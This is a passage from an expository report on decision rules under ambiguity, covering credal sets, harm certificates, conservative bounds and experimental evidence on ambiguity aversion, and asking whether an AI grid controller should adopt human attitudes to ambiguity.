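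The best policy may also need a memory. Grand-Clément credits this result to Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem (2013) and illustrates it with two possible models of the world. In one model, the first action leads to a rewarding state and the second to an unrewarding one. In the other model, they are reversed. The agent returns to the starting state after each attempt. A memoryless agent can do no better than choose at random each time, but an agent with a memory can choose at random once, learn which action is rewarded, and take that action from then on. With a discount factor of 0.9, the worst-case total reward is about 2.4 without memory and 4.3 with it.

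Minimax regret is hard to compute even with rectangular sets. The benchmark policy changes with the transition probabilities, so a planner cannot choose the worst probabilities separately at each step. *Adaptive Policy Portfolios for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) proves that finding the lowest achievable regret is both NP-hard and coNP-hard. If the policy must be memoryless and deterministic and the process never revisits a state, the problem is $\Sigma_2^p$-complete. Problems in the class $\Sigma_2^p$ ask whether some choice works against every possible response, and they may remain hard even with an instant solver for NP problems.

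Rules that permit several acts are difficult to plan with because of how much information the planner has to carry backwards from later decisions. Kikuti, Cozman and Shirota Filho (2010), in *Sequential decision making with partially ordered preferences*, show that a planner using the worst-case or Hurwicz rule can replace each later decision with a range of expected payoffs, provided each chance event has its own constraints. This method finds what an agent that reconsiders at every step would do, which may differ from the best complete plan.

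To apply maximality or E-admissibility, a planner has to keep the full expression for the value of every permitted continuation, not just its range. If it records only that one continuation is worth 55 to 63 and another 56 to 64, it cannot tell whether the second is better by 1 under every distribution. The number of policies can grow exponentially. A decision with two actions and 16 possible combinations of earlier information already has 65,536 policies.

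The programs can also become very large. A five-level tree with a different event at every chance node has 31 events, so the linear program for one strategy has $2^{31}$ variables, about two billion. The programs are much smaller when the same events recur throughout the tree, and Kikuti and colleagues solved these quickly for up to ten events. A method that works directly with products of probabilities took minutes for five events and often failed to converge.

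### Checking a harm bound and proving that an act is best

A harm certificate concerns one policy. For the relay, it consists of three numbers: 0.014 before the first evening, 0.018 after a surge and 0.01 after a quiet evening. A verifier checks that the last two numbers are at least the corresponding worst chances of harm on the second evening, and that the first is at least $0.018p + 0.01(1-p)$ at $p = 0.1$ and $p = 0.5$. The numbers need not be exact. The larger values 0.015, 0.019 and 0.011 also pass these checks and prove that the relay meets a limit of 0.015. The verifier doesn't need to know how anyone found the numbers or which other policies were available.

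Producing the certificate can also be easier than choosing the policy. For rectangular sets with linear constraints, *Quantitative Analysis of $\omega$-Regular Robust MDPs* (2026) gives a linear program that computes the worst-case probability that a fixed policy violates a safety condition in polynomial time. If the policy is not yet fixed, deciding whether the agent can reach a given probability of satisfying the condition is as hard as solving a class of games with no known polynomial-time algorithm.

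Proving that an act is best requires information about its rivals. Under the worst-case rule, a solver can prove that Shutdown is best by showing that it guarantees 60 and that each rival is worth less than 60 under some distribution. Setting $p = 0.5$ works for both rivals, since it makes Full load worth 50 and Reduced load worth 55. A solver can prove that an act is E-admissible by supplying one distribution under which no rival is better. It can prove that Reduced load is not E-admissible by supplying the 20–80 mixture of Full load and Shutdown described earlier, which beats Reduced load in both outcomes.

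The number of rival policies grows quickly in sequential problems. With three actions in each of 20 states, there are about 3.5 billion simple policies. If the set is rectangular, a verifier for the worst-case rule needs only 60 comparisons, because it can use the recursion to check that no action in any state improves on the claimed values. For minimax regret, no such short check exists in general unless NP equals coNP, because the problem is coNP-hard.

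A designer can therefore let an untrusted program search for a policy by any method and rely on a small verifier to enforce the harm limit, as in Dalrymple's gatekeeper. If the search misses the best policy, the operator loses some payoff, but the harm bound still holds. But the certificate does not show that the controller followed its payoff rule. An operator who also wants that assurance should prefer a rule whose choices are easy to check, which counts against minimax regret in long sequential problems.

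### Bounds that err towards caution

If finding the exact worst case takes too much computation, a verifier can replace the credal set with an outer approximation, a larger set that is easier to handle. The highest probability of harm over the larger set is at least as high as over the original, so any act that passes meets the limit, but some safe acts fail.

The relay example shows how much caution this can add. If the surge probability $p$ is unknown but the same on both evenings, the chance of exactly one surge is $2p(1-p)$, which is at most 0.5. The true worst-case probability of harm is therefore 0.01. The earlier calculation gave 0.014 because it allowed $p$ to change after the first evening.

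Interval arithmetic is simpler still. It treats $p$ (between 0.1 and 0.5) and $1-p$ (between 0.5 and 0.9) as if they could vary independently, and multiplies their upper limits. The chance of exactly one surge is then at most 2 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.9. The verifier can tighten this bound by splitting the interval for $p$ into pieces, bounding the chance on each piece and taking the highest result.

| Method | Bound on the chance of harm | Under a limit of 0.015 |
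|---|---|---|
| Exact, same $p$ on both evenings | 0.010 | passes |
| Backward recursion, $p$ may change | 0.014 | passes |
| Interval arithmetic, whole interval | 0.018 | fails |
| Interval arithmetic, two equal pieces | 0.014 | passes |
| Interval arithmetic, four equal pieces | 0.012 | passes |

Splitting also becomes slow with many unknowns, since halving the range of each of 20 unknowns produces more than a million pieces. In their 2005 paper on decision trees, Kikuti and colleagues used a method that turns the problem into a linear program by replacing each product of unknowns with a new variable. The program's solution is an upper bound on the true maximum, and the method splits the ranges only where the new variables are too far from the products they replace. For the relay, the new variable $w$ stands for $p^2$. Since $(0.5-p)^2$ cannot be negative, $w$ must be at least $p - 0.25$,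 and this constraint alone gives the exact bound of 0.01. In credal networks, assuming epistemic irrelevance instead of strong independence also enlarges the set, so the resulting bound is sound, and on trees it can be computed in polynomial time.

Liell-Cock and Staton recommend interval arithmetic as a quick first check before slower methods. In one of their examples, two outcomes with scores of 10 and −10 are always equally likely, so the expected score is 0. Interval arithmetic doesn't use the fact that the two probabilities are equal, so it returns a range from −5 to 5.

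Loose bounds matter more when the controller ranks payoffs. On the grid, interval arithmetic would give Shutdown a lowest expectation of 60 × 0.1 + 60 × 0.5 = 36, although its payoff is always 60, because the method does not use the constraint that the two probabilities add up to 1. Reduced load would score 37 and Full load 50. All three are valid lower bounds, but a worst-case controller that used them would run the line at full load instead of shutting it down. A designer who uses loose bounds for the harm test, where they add caution, should still compute the payoff scores as exactly as possible, because loose scores can lead the controller to a less cautious setting.

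## What experiments show about people's choices under ambiguity

Economists have run hundreds of experiments on how people bet on urns of unknown composition, most of them variations on two problems that Daniel Ellsberg published in 1961. Gilboa and Schmeidler hoped the worst-case rule might explain how people make these bets. The results show how well each rule describes people's choices, but not whether an AI should follow it.

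### Ellsberg's two problems

The first problem has two urns, each with 100 balls. Urn A has 50 red and 50 black balls, while urn B has red and black balls in unknown proportions. A bet pays a prize if a ball drawn from the urn has the colour the bettor named. Many people don't care which colour they bet on, but for either colour they would rather bet on urn A.

No single distribution fits these choices. Let $r$ be the bettor's probability of drawing red from urn B. Preferring urn A for a bet on red means $r$ is below 0.5. Preferring it for a bet on black means $1 - r$ is below 0.5, so $r$ is above 0.5. The bettor's attitude to risk cannot explain the conflict, because every bet has the same two outcomes.

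The second problem uses the urn from the discussion of dynamic inconsistency, with 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow. Most people prefer betting on red to betting on black, but prefer betting on black-or-yellow to betting on red-or-yellow. With probabilities $b$ for black and $y$ for yellow, the first preference requires $\tfrac13 > b$. The second requires $b + y > \tfrac13 + y$, which means $b > \tfrac13$ and contradicts the first. Drawing yellow gives the same result for both bets in each pair, so these choices also violate the sure-thing principle.

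A credal set removes the contradiction. As shown earlier, if $b$ may be anywhere from 1/6 to 1/2, the worst-case rule prefers black-or-yellow to red-or-yellow. It also prefers red to black, because red's worst-case chance is 1/3 and black's is 1/6.

### Gains, losses and unlikely events

Ellsberg suggested in 2011 that researchers may have found so much ambiguity aversion because they kept to problems like his, with moderately likely gains. Kocher, Lahno and Trautmann (2015), in *Ambiguity Aversion is the Exception*, tested other kinds of bet on 501 participants. Each participant received €20 and picked a colour before hearing what it was for. The experimenters had filled one bag with 100 chips in unknown proportions, and drawing a chip of the participant's colour meant winning or losing €20, depending on the bet. The chance of this was about even when the bag could contain two colours and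 about one in ten when it could contain ten.

Participants first chose between the unknown bag and a bag with the corresponding known chance. They then made nine similar choices with different known chances, which revealed the known chance they found as good as the unknown bag. Ambiguity aversion is indicated if that chance is below 0.5 (or 0.1) for a gain, or above it for a loss.

| Bet | Chose the unknown bag | Median equivalent chance | Close to neutral | Median equivalent among the rest |
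|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win €20, even chance | 39% | 0.48 | 63% | 0.43 |
| Win €20, one in ten | 58% | 0.12 | 70% | 0.15 |
| Lose €20, even chance | 48% | 0.53 | 78% | 0.43 |
| Lose €20, one in ten | 63% | 0.09 | 67% | 0.15 |

Most participants were close to neutral on every kind of bet. The others avoided ambiguity for even-chance gains and unlikely losses, and sought it for unlikely gains and even-chance losses. This fourfold pattern agrees with much earlier research, but each median in the last column comes from only 16 to 26 people. For unlikely losses, the full sample leaned toward seeking ambiguity.

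The first choice also makes aversion look more common than it is, because indifferent people still have to pick a bag. If the near-neutral participants in the first row had split evenly and the others had chosen as they did, about 37 per cent would have picked the unknown bag, close to the actual 39 per cent. So 61 per cent of people can choose the known bag even when fewer than a third clearly dislike ambiguity.

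*Off the Charts* (l'Haridon, Vieider and colleagues, 2018), the largest international comparison, found more aversion. The researchers asked 2,939 students in 30 countries to value bets on urns containing eight numbered balls. In the known urn, each number from 1 to 8 appeared once. In the unknown urn, some numbers could be missing and others repeated. The researchers measured ambiguity aversion as the value of a known bet minus the value of the matching unknown bet, divided by the prize. On average, students gave up the equivalent of 8.3 percentage points of winning chance to avoid ambiguity about gains, and average aversion was positive in every country. For losses, the average was 3.4 points. Students in Peru, Tunisia and the United Kingdom were close to neutral about losses, and those in Nigeria sought ambiguity.

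Individual answers varied widely. The best model of personal characteristics explained about 3 per cent of the variation between people. Differences between the bets explained 19 per cent of the remaining variation for gains and about 10 per cent for losses, whereas similar models explained about three quarters for bets with known chances. Much of the rest may be noise, so an average attitude is a poor predictor of what one person will do.

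### Comparing the rules with the pattern

The table below applies four rules to these bets, assuming that people give 70 per cent weight to equal chances for every colour and 30 per cent to any other distribution. An even chance then becomes a range from 0.35 to 0.65, and a one-in-ten chance becomes a range from 0.07 to 0.37. The smooth rule uses λ = 3 for a prize of 1 and weights the ends of each range so that they average 0.5 and 0.1 respectively.

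| Equivalent known chance | Win, even chance | Win, one in ten | Lose, even chance | Lose, one in ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed median, clearly non-neutral people | 0.43 | 0.15 | 0.43 | 0.15 |
| Worst-case rule | 0.35 | 0.07 | 0.65 | 0.37 |
| Hurwicz rule, α = 0.73 | 0.43 | 0.15 | 0.57 | 0.29 |
| Smooth rule | 0.47 | 0.09 | 0.53 | 0.12 |
| Minimax regret, two-way choice | 0.50 | 0.22 | 0.50 | 0.22 |

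The directions matter more than the sizes, because the 30 per cent share was chosen to fit the data. The worst-case and smooth rules imply aversion to all four bets. The Hurwicz rule can fit both kinds of gain, and minimax regret implies neutrality towards even chances.

### The worst-case rule: good for averages, poor for individuals

The worst-case rule requires people to choose the known bag. Kocher and colleagues found that, among participants who were clearly not neutral towards ambiguity, 85 per cent did so for even-chance gains and 72 per cent for unlikely losses, but only 29 per cent did so for unlikely gains and 35 per cent for even-chance losses. Changing the width of the credal set doesn't make the rule fit the last two results, because if the colours are interchangeable, the rule can never value the unknown bag above the known one.

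The international averages fit the rule surprisingly well. Suppose people consider every mixture that gives weight $1-\varepsilon$ to a baseline distribution and $\varepsilon$ to any other. A gain with baseline chance $p$ then has a worst-case chance of $(1-\varepsilon)p$, so they should give up $\varepsilon p$ to avoid ambiguity. For gains, l'Haridon and colleagues fitted the line $0.168p - 0.001$, which is almost exactly $\varepsilon p$ with $\varepsilon = 0.17$. For losses, people should give up $\varepsilon(1-p)$, and the fitted line is $0.081 - 0.095p$, which is close to that formula with $\varepsilon = 0.09$.

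This calculation assumes that people don't distort known probabilities, and it requires about twice as much ambiguity for gains as for losses, even though the urn was the same. Average choices can also resemble those of a worst-case decision-maker when few individuals choose that way. The data are better evidence for using the rule to summarise a population than for attributing it to individuals.

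### The Hurwicz rule and insensitivity to likelihood

A Hurwicz decision-maker avoids an ambiguous even chance of a gain if α is above one half and seeks an ambiguous even chance of a loss if α is below one half, so no single α produces both choices. With α = 0.73 for gains and 0.27 for losses, the rule reproduces all four medians in the table, but this is a weak test because the fit uses three parameters to match four numbers.

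The rule does better at explaining why people often respond too little to differences in likelihood, treating unlikely events as more likely than they are and likely events as less likely. Researchers call this ambiguity-generated insensitivity, and it is distinct from disliking ambiguity. In 2018 Aurélien Baillon, Zhenxing Huang, Asli Selim and Peter Wakker proposed a way to measure the two separately without knowing anyone's beliefs.

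Their method uses matching probabilities. The matching probability $m(E)$ is the known chance of winning that a person finds as good as a bet on event $E$. Take three events, exactly one of which will happen, such as a low, middling or high temperature. Let $m_1$ be the average matching probability for single events and $m_2$ the average for pairs of them. The two measures are

$$\text{aversion} = 1 - m_1 - m_2, \qquad \text{insensitivity} = 1 - 3(m_2 - m_1).$$

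Beliefs cancel out because the three events together must have probability 1. A neutral person has averages of 1/3 and 2/3, so both measures are zero.

Under the Hurwicz rule with a share $\varepsilon$ of any other distribution, insensitivity equals $\varepsilon$ and aversion equals $\varepsilon(2\alpha - 1)$. If the averages are 0.3 and 0.5, insensitivity is 0.4 and aversion is 0.2, so $\alpha$ = 0.75. Choices alone do not generally determine $\alpha$. This calculation works only because it fixes the shape of the set in advance. *Belief hedges* (Baillon, Bleichrodt and colleagues, 2021) develops versions of the two measures that are valid under all the popular theories of ambiguity.

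Insensitivity appears outside student samples too. *Ambiguity attitudes in a large representative sample* (Dimmock, Kouwenberg and Wakker, 2016) reports both insensitivity and aversion in a Dutch population survey. People with greater insensitivity were less likely to own shares or a private business, while aversion was only weakly related to owning shares.

*Zooming in on ambiguity attitudes* (Baillon and Emirmahmutoglu, 2018) found that about a third of participants were close to neutral about very rare events. The others overweighted these events, more so when they judged an event alone than as part of a larger one. Such a person can lose money for certain. In the earlier example, separate bets on two of the events are worth 0.3 each, but a single bet that pays if either happens is worth only 0.5. A trader could sell the person the two separate bets for 0.6 and buy back the combined bet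 for 0.5.

Bleichrodt, Grant and Yang (2023), in *Testing Hurwicz Expected Utility*, tested whether each person has a stable α. In their model, an event that a person thinks has probability $p$ has the lower probability

$$\gamma(p) = \frac{(1-\beta)p}{1+\beta-2\beta p},$$

and the upper probability $1 - \gamma(1-p)$. The parameter $\beta$ measures how much ambiguity the person perceives and may differ between subjects such as weather and football, but α should stay the same. With $\beta = 0.4$ and α = 0.6, an even chance counts as 0.46 and a one-in-eight chance as about 0.135, so the same person underweights the first and overweights the second.

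In the main experiment, 48 students in Canberra bet on temperatures in Canberra and Paris and on attendance at a Barcelona football match. To find an even chance, the researchers adjusted a threshold until the student was equally willing to bet on either side of it. They then split each resulting range the same way to find chances of one quarter and one eighth. Finally, the students compared bets paying 1,000 Australian dollars with sure amounts.

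For about 60 per cent of students, the three estimates of α differed by less than 0.20. Correlations between the estimates ranged from 0.56 to 0.76, and the researchers could not reject the hypothesis that average α was the same for all three topics. A second experiment, with 34 students and fewer assumptions, gave a similar result. But a sample of 48 could be too small to detect moderate differences, and only one randomly selected student played a choice for real money. The model also fitted the answers no better than two standard curves that do not use credal sets. α is therefore a reasonable description of many people's attitudes to gains, but the experiments do not show that these people reason with lower and upper expectations.

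### The smooth rule and two-stage lotteries

The smooth rule puts weights on possible distributions, much as if someone had drawn an urn's composition at random from a known list. Halevy (2007), in *Ellsberg Revisited*, tested whether people treat an unknown urn like such a lottery. Participants in Vancouver bet on a colour in each of four ten-ball urns and named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. In one round, 104 people could win 2 Canadian dollars per urn, and in another, 38 people could win 20.

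| Urn | Average price, $2 prize | Average price, $20 prize |
|---|---|---|
| Five red, five black | 1.06 | 8.37 |
| Unknown composition | 0.88 | 6.66 |
| Number of red balls drawn evenly from 0 to 10 | 0.93 | 7.25 |
| All red or all black, with equal chances | 0.95 | 7.74 |

The last two urns are compound lotteries, in which one draw settles the composition and another settles the bet. Anyone who multiplies the probabilities correctly gets an even chance of winning and should price these urns the same as the first. Of the 23 participants who gave all three urns with known odds the same price, 22 were neutral to ambiguity, giving the unknown urn that price too. Only 6 of the other 119 participants were neutral to ambiguity.

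A person who also applies a concave smooth function to known lotteries ranks the first urn above the third and the third above the fourth, because the fourth urn's chance of winning is the most spread out. Halevy classified 58 of the 142 participants as closest to this preference and another 58 as closest to a theory by Uzi Segal, in which people value the first and fourth urns alike but the third differently. The two groups partly cancel each other in the averages. The classification is rough because 47 people priced the urns in an order that fitted neither theory, and Halevy assigned them by allowing for errors.

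Only one of the 142 participants in this experiment answered as the standard form of the worst-case rule predicts, with equal prices for the three known urns and a lower price for the unknown one. However, matching this prediction required participants to set three identical prices by moving a lever on a scale, and some versions of the rule make no prediction about compound lotteries.

Later work found a weaker connection between people's attitudes to ambiguity and their treatment of compound lotteries. *Experiments on Compound Risk in Relation to Simple Risk and to Ambiguity* (Abdellaoui, Klibanoff and Placido, 2015) found that most ambiguity-neutral participants valued compound lotteries differently from simple ones. Almost a quarter of those who treated the two alike were not neutral to ambiguity, and all of these were in the more mathematically trained part of the sample. *Ellsberg Re-revisited*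 (2016), whose participants included policymakers, found a much stronger connection when the chances of the different compositions were subjective than when they were known.

Wu, Fehr and colleagues (2024), in *On the Psychological Foundations of Ambiguity and Compound Risk Aversion*, tested for a causal effect by teaching 65 students in Hamburg to reduce a compound lottery to a single probability and teaching another 65 some Dutch grammar. Participants then gave matching probabilities $m(E)$ and $m(E^c)$ for an event $E$ and its opposite $E^c$. The measure of aversion is $1 - m(E) - m(E^c)$, so 22 per cent means that the two matching probabilities added up to 78 per cent.

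| Type of bet | Aversion after Dutch lesson | Aversion after probability lesson |
|---|---|---|
| Compound lottery, compositions equally likely | 14.4% | 2.3% |
| Compound lottery, compositions not equally likely | 13.9% | 4.3% |
| Envelope of unknown composition | 22.2% | 17.8% |
| Share price in Hong Kong | 26.2% | 21.4% |

The lesson removed most of the aversion to compound lotteries. Ambiguity aversion fell less, and those falls could easily be due to chance. The correlation between the two attitudes dropped from 0.64 to about zero for the equally likely compositions. The groups were too small to rule out a fall in ambiguity aversion of about 12 percentage points for the unknown envelope, but the results make it unlikely that ambiguity aversion is mainly a failure to multiply probabilities.

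This result supports the rules more than Halevy's does. Under both the standard worst-case rule and the smooth rule in the form that Klibanoff and colleagues intended, a person treats known compound lotteries correctly but still dislikes unknown chances. Few subjects in Vancouver behaved this way, but the taught students in Hamburg did on average.

There is less evidence about the variational family. *Measuring ambiguity attitude* (Baillon, Bleichrodt and colleagues, 2017) derives a measure of ambiguity aversion from the multiplier rule and applies it to the American and Dutch populations, but estimating a parameter within a rule does not show that people follow that rule rather than another.

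### Minimax regret and the choice of colour

Neither Halevy nor Kocher and colleagues set out to test minimax regret, but the rule makes an unusual prediction about such experiments because an option's regret depends on the other options available. With the intervals used above, suppose a participant whose colour is already fixed chooses between a bag with a known chance of 0.1 and a bag with an unknown chance between 0.07 and 0.37. The largest regret is 0.27 for the known bag and 0.03 for the unknown one, so the rule selects the unknown bag.

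If the participant can still bet on any of the ten colours, minimax regret selects the known bag instead. Another colour could have a chance of 0.37 while the chosen one has 0.07, so every bet on the unknown bag has a largest regret of 0.30, while the known bag's is still 0.27. With an even chance, the two bags tie if the colour is fixed, but the rule selects the known bag if the participant can choose the colour. Minimax regret can therefore explain Ellsberg's original results without any general dislike of ambiguity.

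An experiment could test this by varying only when people choose their colour. The closest evidence is a pilot by l'Haridon and colleagues, who found no sign that letting participants choose the winning number made a difference. They ran it to check whether people distrusted the experimenters, not to test regret.

### Whether people rank the options at all

E-admissibility and maximality allow for people who cannot rank two bets, but experiments that force people to choose one cannot detect this. Eric Danan and Anthony Ziegelmeyer (2006) let participants pay a small amount to postpone a decision, and concluded that their preferences were significantly incomplete. The options were lotteries with known chances, so ambiguity cannot have been the only cause of the incompleteness.

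Elena Cettolin and Arno Riedl (2019) studied choices between bets with known and unknown chances of winning, and let participants leave the decision to a random device. Many did so at several different known chances. The credal rules differ on which known chances should make a person willing to randomize. If the unknown chance is between 0.35 and 0.65, a worst-case decision-maker is willing to randomize only when the known chance is exactly 0.35, because mixing an ambiguous bet with a known chance provides no hedge. A Hurwicz decision-maker is also indifferent at only one known chance. E-admissibility and maximality permit either bet whenever the known chance is between 0.35 and 0.65.

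Repeated randomizing is evidence against the worst-case and Hurwicz rules, but it does not prove that preferences are incomplete, because a smooth decision-maker also likes to mix two bets of nearly equal value. With λ = 3 and equal weights on the two ends, such a person would prefer a coin toss between the bets when the known chance is between about 0.45 and 0.48. The width of the range over which someone randomizes is therefore more informative than the fact that they randomize. Some participants may also randomize because they find the decision tedious.

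### How the method changes the answer

Experimenters often ask many questions and pay for one at random, which can give participants a hedge. Suppose someone may bet on red from the unknown urn in one question and on black from it in another. If $q$ is the share of red balls and each question is equally likely to count, taking both bets wins with probability

$$\tfrac12 q + \tfrac12(1-q) = \tfrac12,$$

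whatever $q$ is. An ambiguity-averse participant who considers the questions together can choose the unknown urn twice and appear neutral.

Baillon, Halevy and Li (2022), in *Randomize at your own Risk*, tested more than 400 participants, in five groups with different arrangements, to see whether people do this. They concluded that about half of the ambiguity-averse participants combined their choices in this way and the other half considered each choice alone. Random payment can therefore hide much aversion. Wu and colleagues asked about both an event and its opposite and paid for one question, so their 22 per cent may be too low, although they shuffled the questions to discourage hedging. Halevy avoided the problem by paying for all four bets. In the experiment by Kocher and colleagues, each participant bet on one colour throughout, so they could not hedge in this way.

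Prices can have the opposite effect. In a 2011 study, Stefan Trautmann, Ferdinand Vieider and Peter Wakker found that some people who chose an ambiguous bet over one with known odds would still pay less for it. They argued that buying prices overstate ambiguity aversion because people also dislike the prospect of losing what they paid. Halevy's participants asked an average of $1.06 to sell an even chance of $2, more than its expected value of $1. This may be because people ask more for things they already own. If that raised the prices of all four urns about equally, it would have little effect on the comparison between them.

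Valuing known and unknown bets separately adds noise, because each valuation has its own error and the researcher subtracts one from the other. l'Haridon and colleagues give this as one possible reason for the large unexplained variation in their data. With matching probabilities, participants compare the two bets directly and give only one answer, but the comparison draws their attention to what they don't know. In 1995 Craig Fox and Amos Tversky found that people valued known and unknown bets about equally when each person saw only one of the two.

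This may be why the international study found little ambiguity seeking. Its participants valued gains with known probabilities in one block of questions and gains with unknown probabilities in the next, so they had less reason to compare the two than people choosing between bags. They could still compare them, though, because every student saw both urns. The size of the prize may also matter, because related work with larger stakes found some ambiguity seeking for unlikely gains when the researchers doubled the amounts.

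Letting people choose the winning colour removes one reason for suspicion, because the experimenter cannot rig the urn against their choice in advance. *Ambiguity attitudes and social interactions* (Charness, Karni and Levin, 2013) reports an experiment that did this. A large majority of participants were neutral towards ambiguity. Many others made choices that did not fit any consistent attitude, and few were ambiguity-averse or ambiguity-seeking.

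### Results that hold up, and contests between rules

The most robust result is that people are, on average, averse to ambiguity when they have about an even chance of a gain. This aversion appears in direct choices, selling prices and matching probabilities, with prizes from $2 to $20, and in bets on share prices as well as urns. Its size is much less certain. The median participant in the two-colour experiment by Kocher and colleagues gave up about 2 percentage points of winning chance to avoid ambiguity, whereas the average in the Dutch-grammar group of Wu and colleagues was about 11. Insensitivity to likelihood also recurs across countries and methods. In many direct comparisons, people seek ambiguity for losses and unlikely gains, but this preference weakens or disappears when they value the bets separately.

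These results suggest that a rule that allows only ambiguity aversion is unlikely to describe everyone. In their review of earlier comparisons of models, Bleichrodt and colleagues report that the Hurwicz rule and others that allow both ambiguity aversion and ambiguity seeking did better than models that allow only aversion. Models in which attitudes depend on the source of the uncertainty also did better than models in which they don't.

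Investment choices can distinguish between decision rules that predict the same urn bets. In 2014 David Ahn, Syngjoo Choi, Douglas Gale and Shachar Kariv asked students to divide money among three assets, each paying in a different state. The students knew the probability of one state but not of the other two. Many held equal amounts of the two ambiguous assets even when their prices differed, which made their payoff independent of the unknown probabilities. The worst-case rule, and the Hurwicz rule with enough weight on the worst case, explain this easily, because under them a small difference in price does not justify any exposure to ambiguity. A smooth decision-maker would buy at least slightly more of the cheaper asset. The students differed widely, and no single rule fit them all.

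The review *Ambiguity attitudes* (2015) found mixed evidence that attitudes measured in the laboratory predict what people do outside it. L'Haridon and colleagues cite a large field experiment in India in which measured ambiguity aversion was not correlated with buying insurance.

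## Whether an AI should share human attitudes to ambiguity

An AI that runs a power line acts for other people, and many people dislike ambiguity. It may seem to follow that the AI should dislike it too. The argument has three premises:

1. The controller chooses on behalf of the people who own the line, use its power or live near it.
2. Whoever chooses on behalf of others should treat ambiguity as they would.
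3. Those people are averse to ambiguity.

Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, start from something close to the second premise. They hold that AI agents serve their users best by adopting the attitudes to risk that best fulfil the users' goals. This doesn't require agents to copy their users' attitudes, since a nervous investor may do better with an adviser who isn't nervous. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, explain that a designer cannot leave the matter open, because nobody can specify their preferences in advance for every decision a system will face, and the system's default attitude determines its choices in the remaining cases.

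### Whose attitude counts

The third premise is true on average for even chances of a gain. But many people are close to neutral towards ambiguity, and some seek it when facing losses or unlikely gains. Dembo and colleagues test decision rules on each person separately because they consider these differences well documented.

Suppose five people have a say in how the grid controller behaves, and their values of α, the weight on the worst case, are 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 1 and 1. Anyone with α below 0.75 prefers Full load to Shutdown, so Full load would win a vote three to two. But the average α is 0.76, and a controller that used it would shut the line down. Averaging also gives people a reason to exaggerate. If the person at 0.7 claimed to be at 0.6, the average would fall to 0.74 and the controller would choose Full load.

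In its October 2024 call for proposals, ARIA offered £3.4m for work on the social side of its programme, including bargaining methods for people with irreconcilable risk tolerances. It also asked for ways to elicit societal risk curves, which plot how often accidents happen against the number of deaths they cause. Such a curve can help to set the harm limit, but it doesn't determine how to act when the frequencies are unknown. In her revised thesis, Ammann extends the aim to cases where people's risk attitudes are only partly known. She wants specifications close to what the affected publics "would endorse on reflection".

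### What people endorse on reflection

In 1974 Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky gave 29 people a choice problem by Maurice Allais, showed them an argument against the choices they had made, and let them choose again. All the probabilities in Allais's problem are known, and it tests the sure-thing principle, which Ellsberg's typical bettors also violate. Violating the principle was still the most common pattern after people had read the arguments, but the choices were hypothetical and the sample was small.

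A later experiment at the University of Osnabrück repeated the test with 147 participants and real payments. At first, 60 of them violated the principle and 87 complied. After reading the argument for the principle, 32 of the 60 switched to complying. After reading Allais's argument against it, 33 of the 87 switched to violating it. The number of violations hardly changed, from 60 to 61, although 65 people had switched.

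In 2022, Kirby Nielsen and John Rehbeck obtained a result more favourable to the sure-thing principle. They first asked people which principles they wanted their choices to satisfy, and 83 per cent chose this one, but three quarters of those people then violated it. When the experimenters pointed out the conflict, 34 per cent of this group changed their choices, 16 per cent gave up the principle, and the other half did neither.

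The evidence on ambiguity itself is older and informal. In *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961), Ellsberg reported that several sophisticated people, including Savage himself, had reconsidered their choices that violated Savage's axioms and still wished to keep those choices.

A designer therefore cannot assume that people's first answers reflect the attitude they would endorse. The Osnabrück results also suggest that people's answers depend on which argument they have just read, so anyone eliciting attitudes for a specification should show every participant the arguments on both sides.

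### Choices by officials

The second premise would be easier to accept if people who decide for the public treated ambiguity as private individuals do. Berger and Bosetti (2020), in *Are Policymakers Ambiguity Averse?*, tested 80 participants at the 2015 Paris climate conference, most of them negotiators, and 189 students in Milan. Each person compared a known urn, half red and half black, with three others and could also declare indifference:

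- an urn that was all red or all black, depending on a coin toss;
- an urn of unknown composition, which one expert judged to be all red and another all black;
- an urn of 100 balls in unknown proportions.

The policymakers were generally averse to ambiguity. Their country of origin and quantitative training affected how they treated the coin-toss urn, but not how they treated unknown chances.

These officials were betting for themselves, with a one in 50 chance of playing for €50. Berger and Bosetti acknowledge that betting on plain urns is very different from the decisions policymakers face at work. The study is good evidence that experienced officials have the attitude, but it provides little evidence about whether they apply it on the public's behalf or whether the public would want them to.

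The number of decisions also matters. A resident may dislike one ambiguous bet but not mind a hundred unrelated ones, because good surprises on some can offset bad surprises on others. An operator with a hundred separate lines could reasonably be less averse to ambiguity than any of its customers. That argument fails if every line has the same unknown surge probability.

### Mistake, reason or taste

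If ambiguity aversion is a mistake, an AI that copies it serves people badly. Halevy's finding that people who price compound lotteries correctly are mostly neutral to ambiguity points that way. Another experiment gives a clearer example of error. A bet pays if two balls drawn from the same urn match in colour. If $q$ is the share of red balls, the chance of winning is

$$q^2 + (1-q)^2 = \tfrac12 + 2\left(q - \tfrac12\right)^2,$$

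which is never below one half. The unknown urn is therefore at least as good as an urn with equal numbers of each colour, whatever it contains. Even so, 45 per cent of participants preferred the known urn, and participants were willing to pay 8.5 per cent more for it. None of the worst-case, Hurwicz, smooth or minimax regret rules gives a reason for that preference.

People may also be wary of betting against someone better informed, as Al-Najjar and Weinstein suggested. In *Is Ambiguity Aversion a Preference?*, Chen removed the difference in information in typical Ellsberg experiments but left the ambiguity, and participants then preferred the ambiguous bet. If this explanation is right, a controller should be wary of the trader offering the Standby contract, who may know more than it does, but has no such reason to be wary of the weather. A general aversion copied from people would not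 distinguish between the two.

Defenders reply that many people who dislike ambiguity can calculate well. In *Ellsberg Re-revisited*, the earlier version of Berger and Bosetti's study, most participants treated simple compound lotteries correctly when the chances were known but were not neutral to ambiguity. Aydogan, Berger and Bosetti (2023), in *Unraveling Ambiguity Aversion*, found the same combination among mathematically sophisticated participants. Itzhak Gilboa and co-authors argue that such people may recognise that expected utility requires more information than they have.

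The reply makes it plausible that some ambiguity aversion is reasonable, but it also weakens the argument from delegation. If missing evidence is a good reason for caution, the controller has that reason whenever it lacks evidence, however many people agree. People's attitudes matter in themselves only where aversion is a matter of taste, rather than a mistake or something the evidence requires. If a resident simply prefers known risks, for example, a controller acting for that resident should take the preference into account.

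### Caution counted more than once

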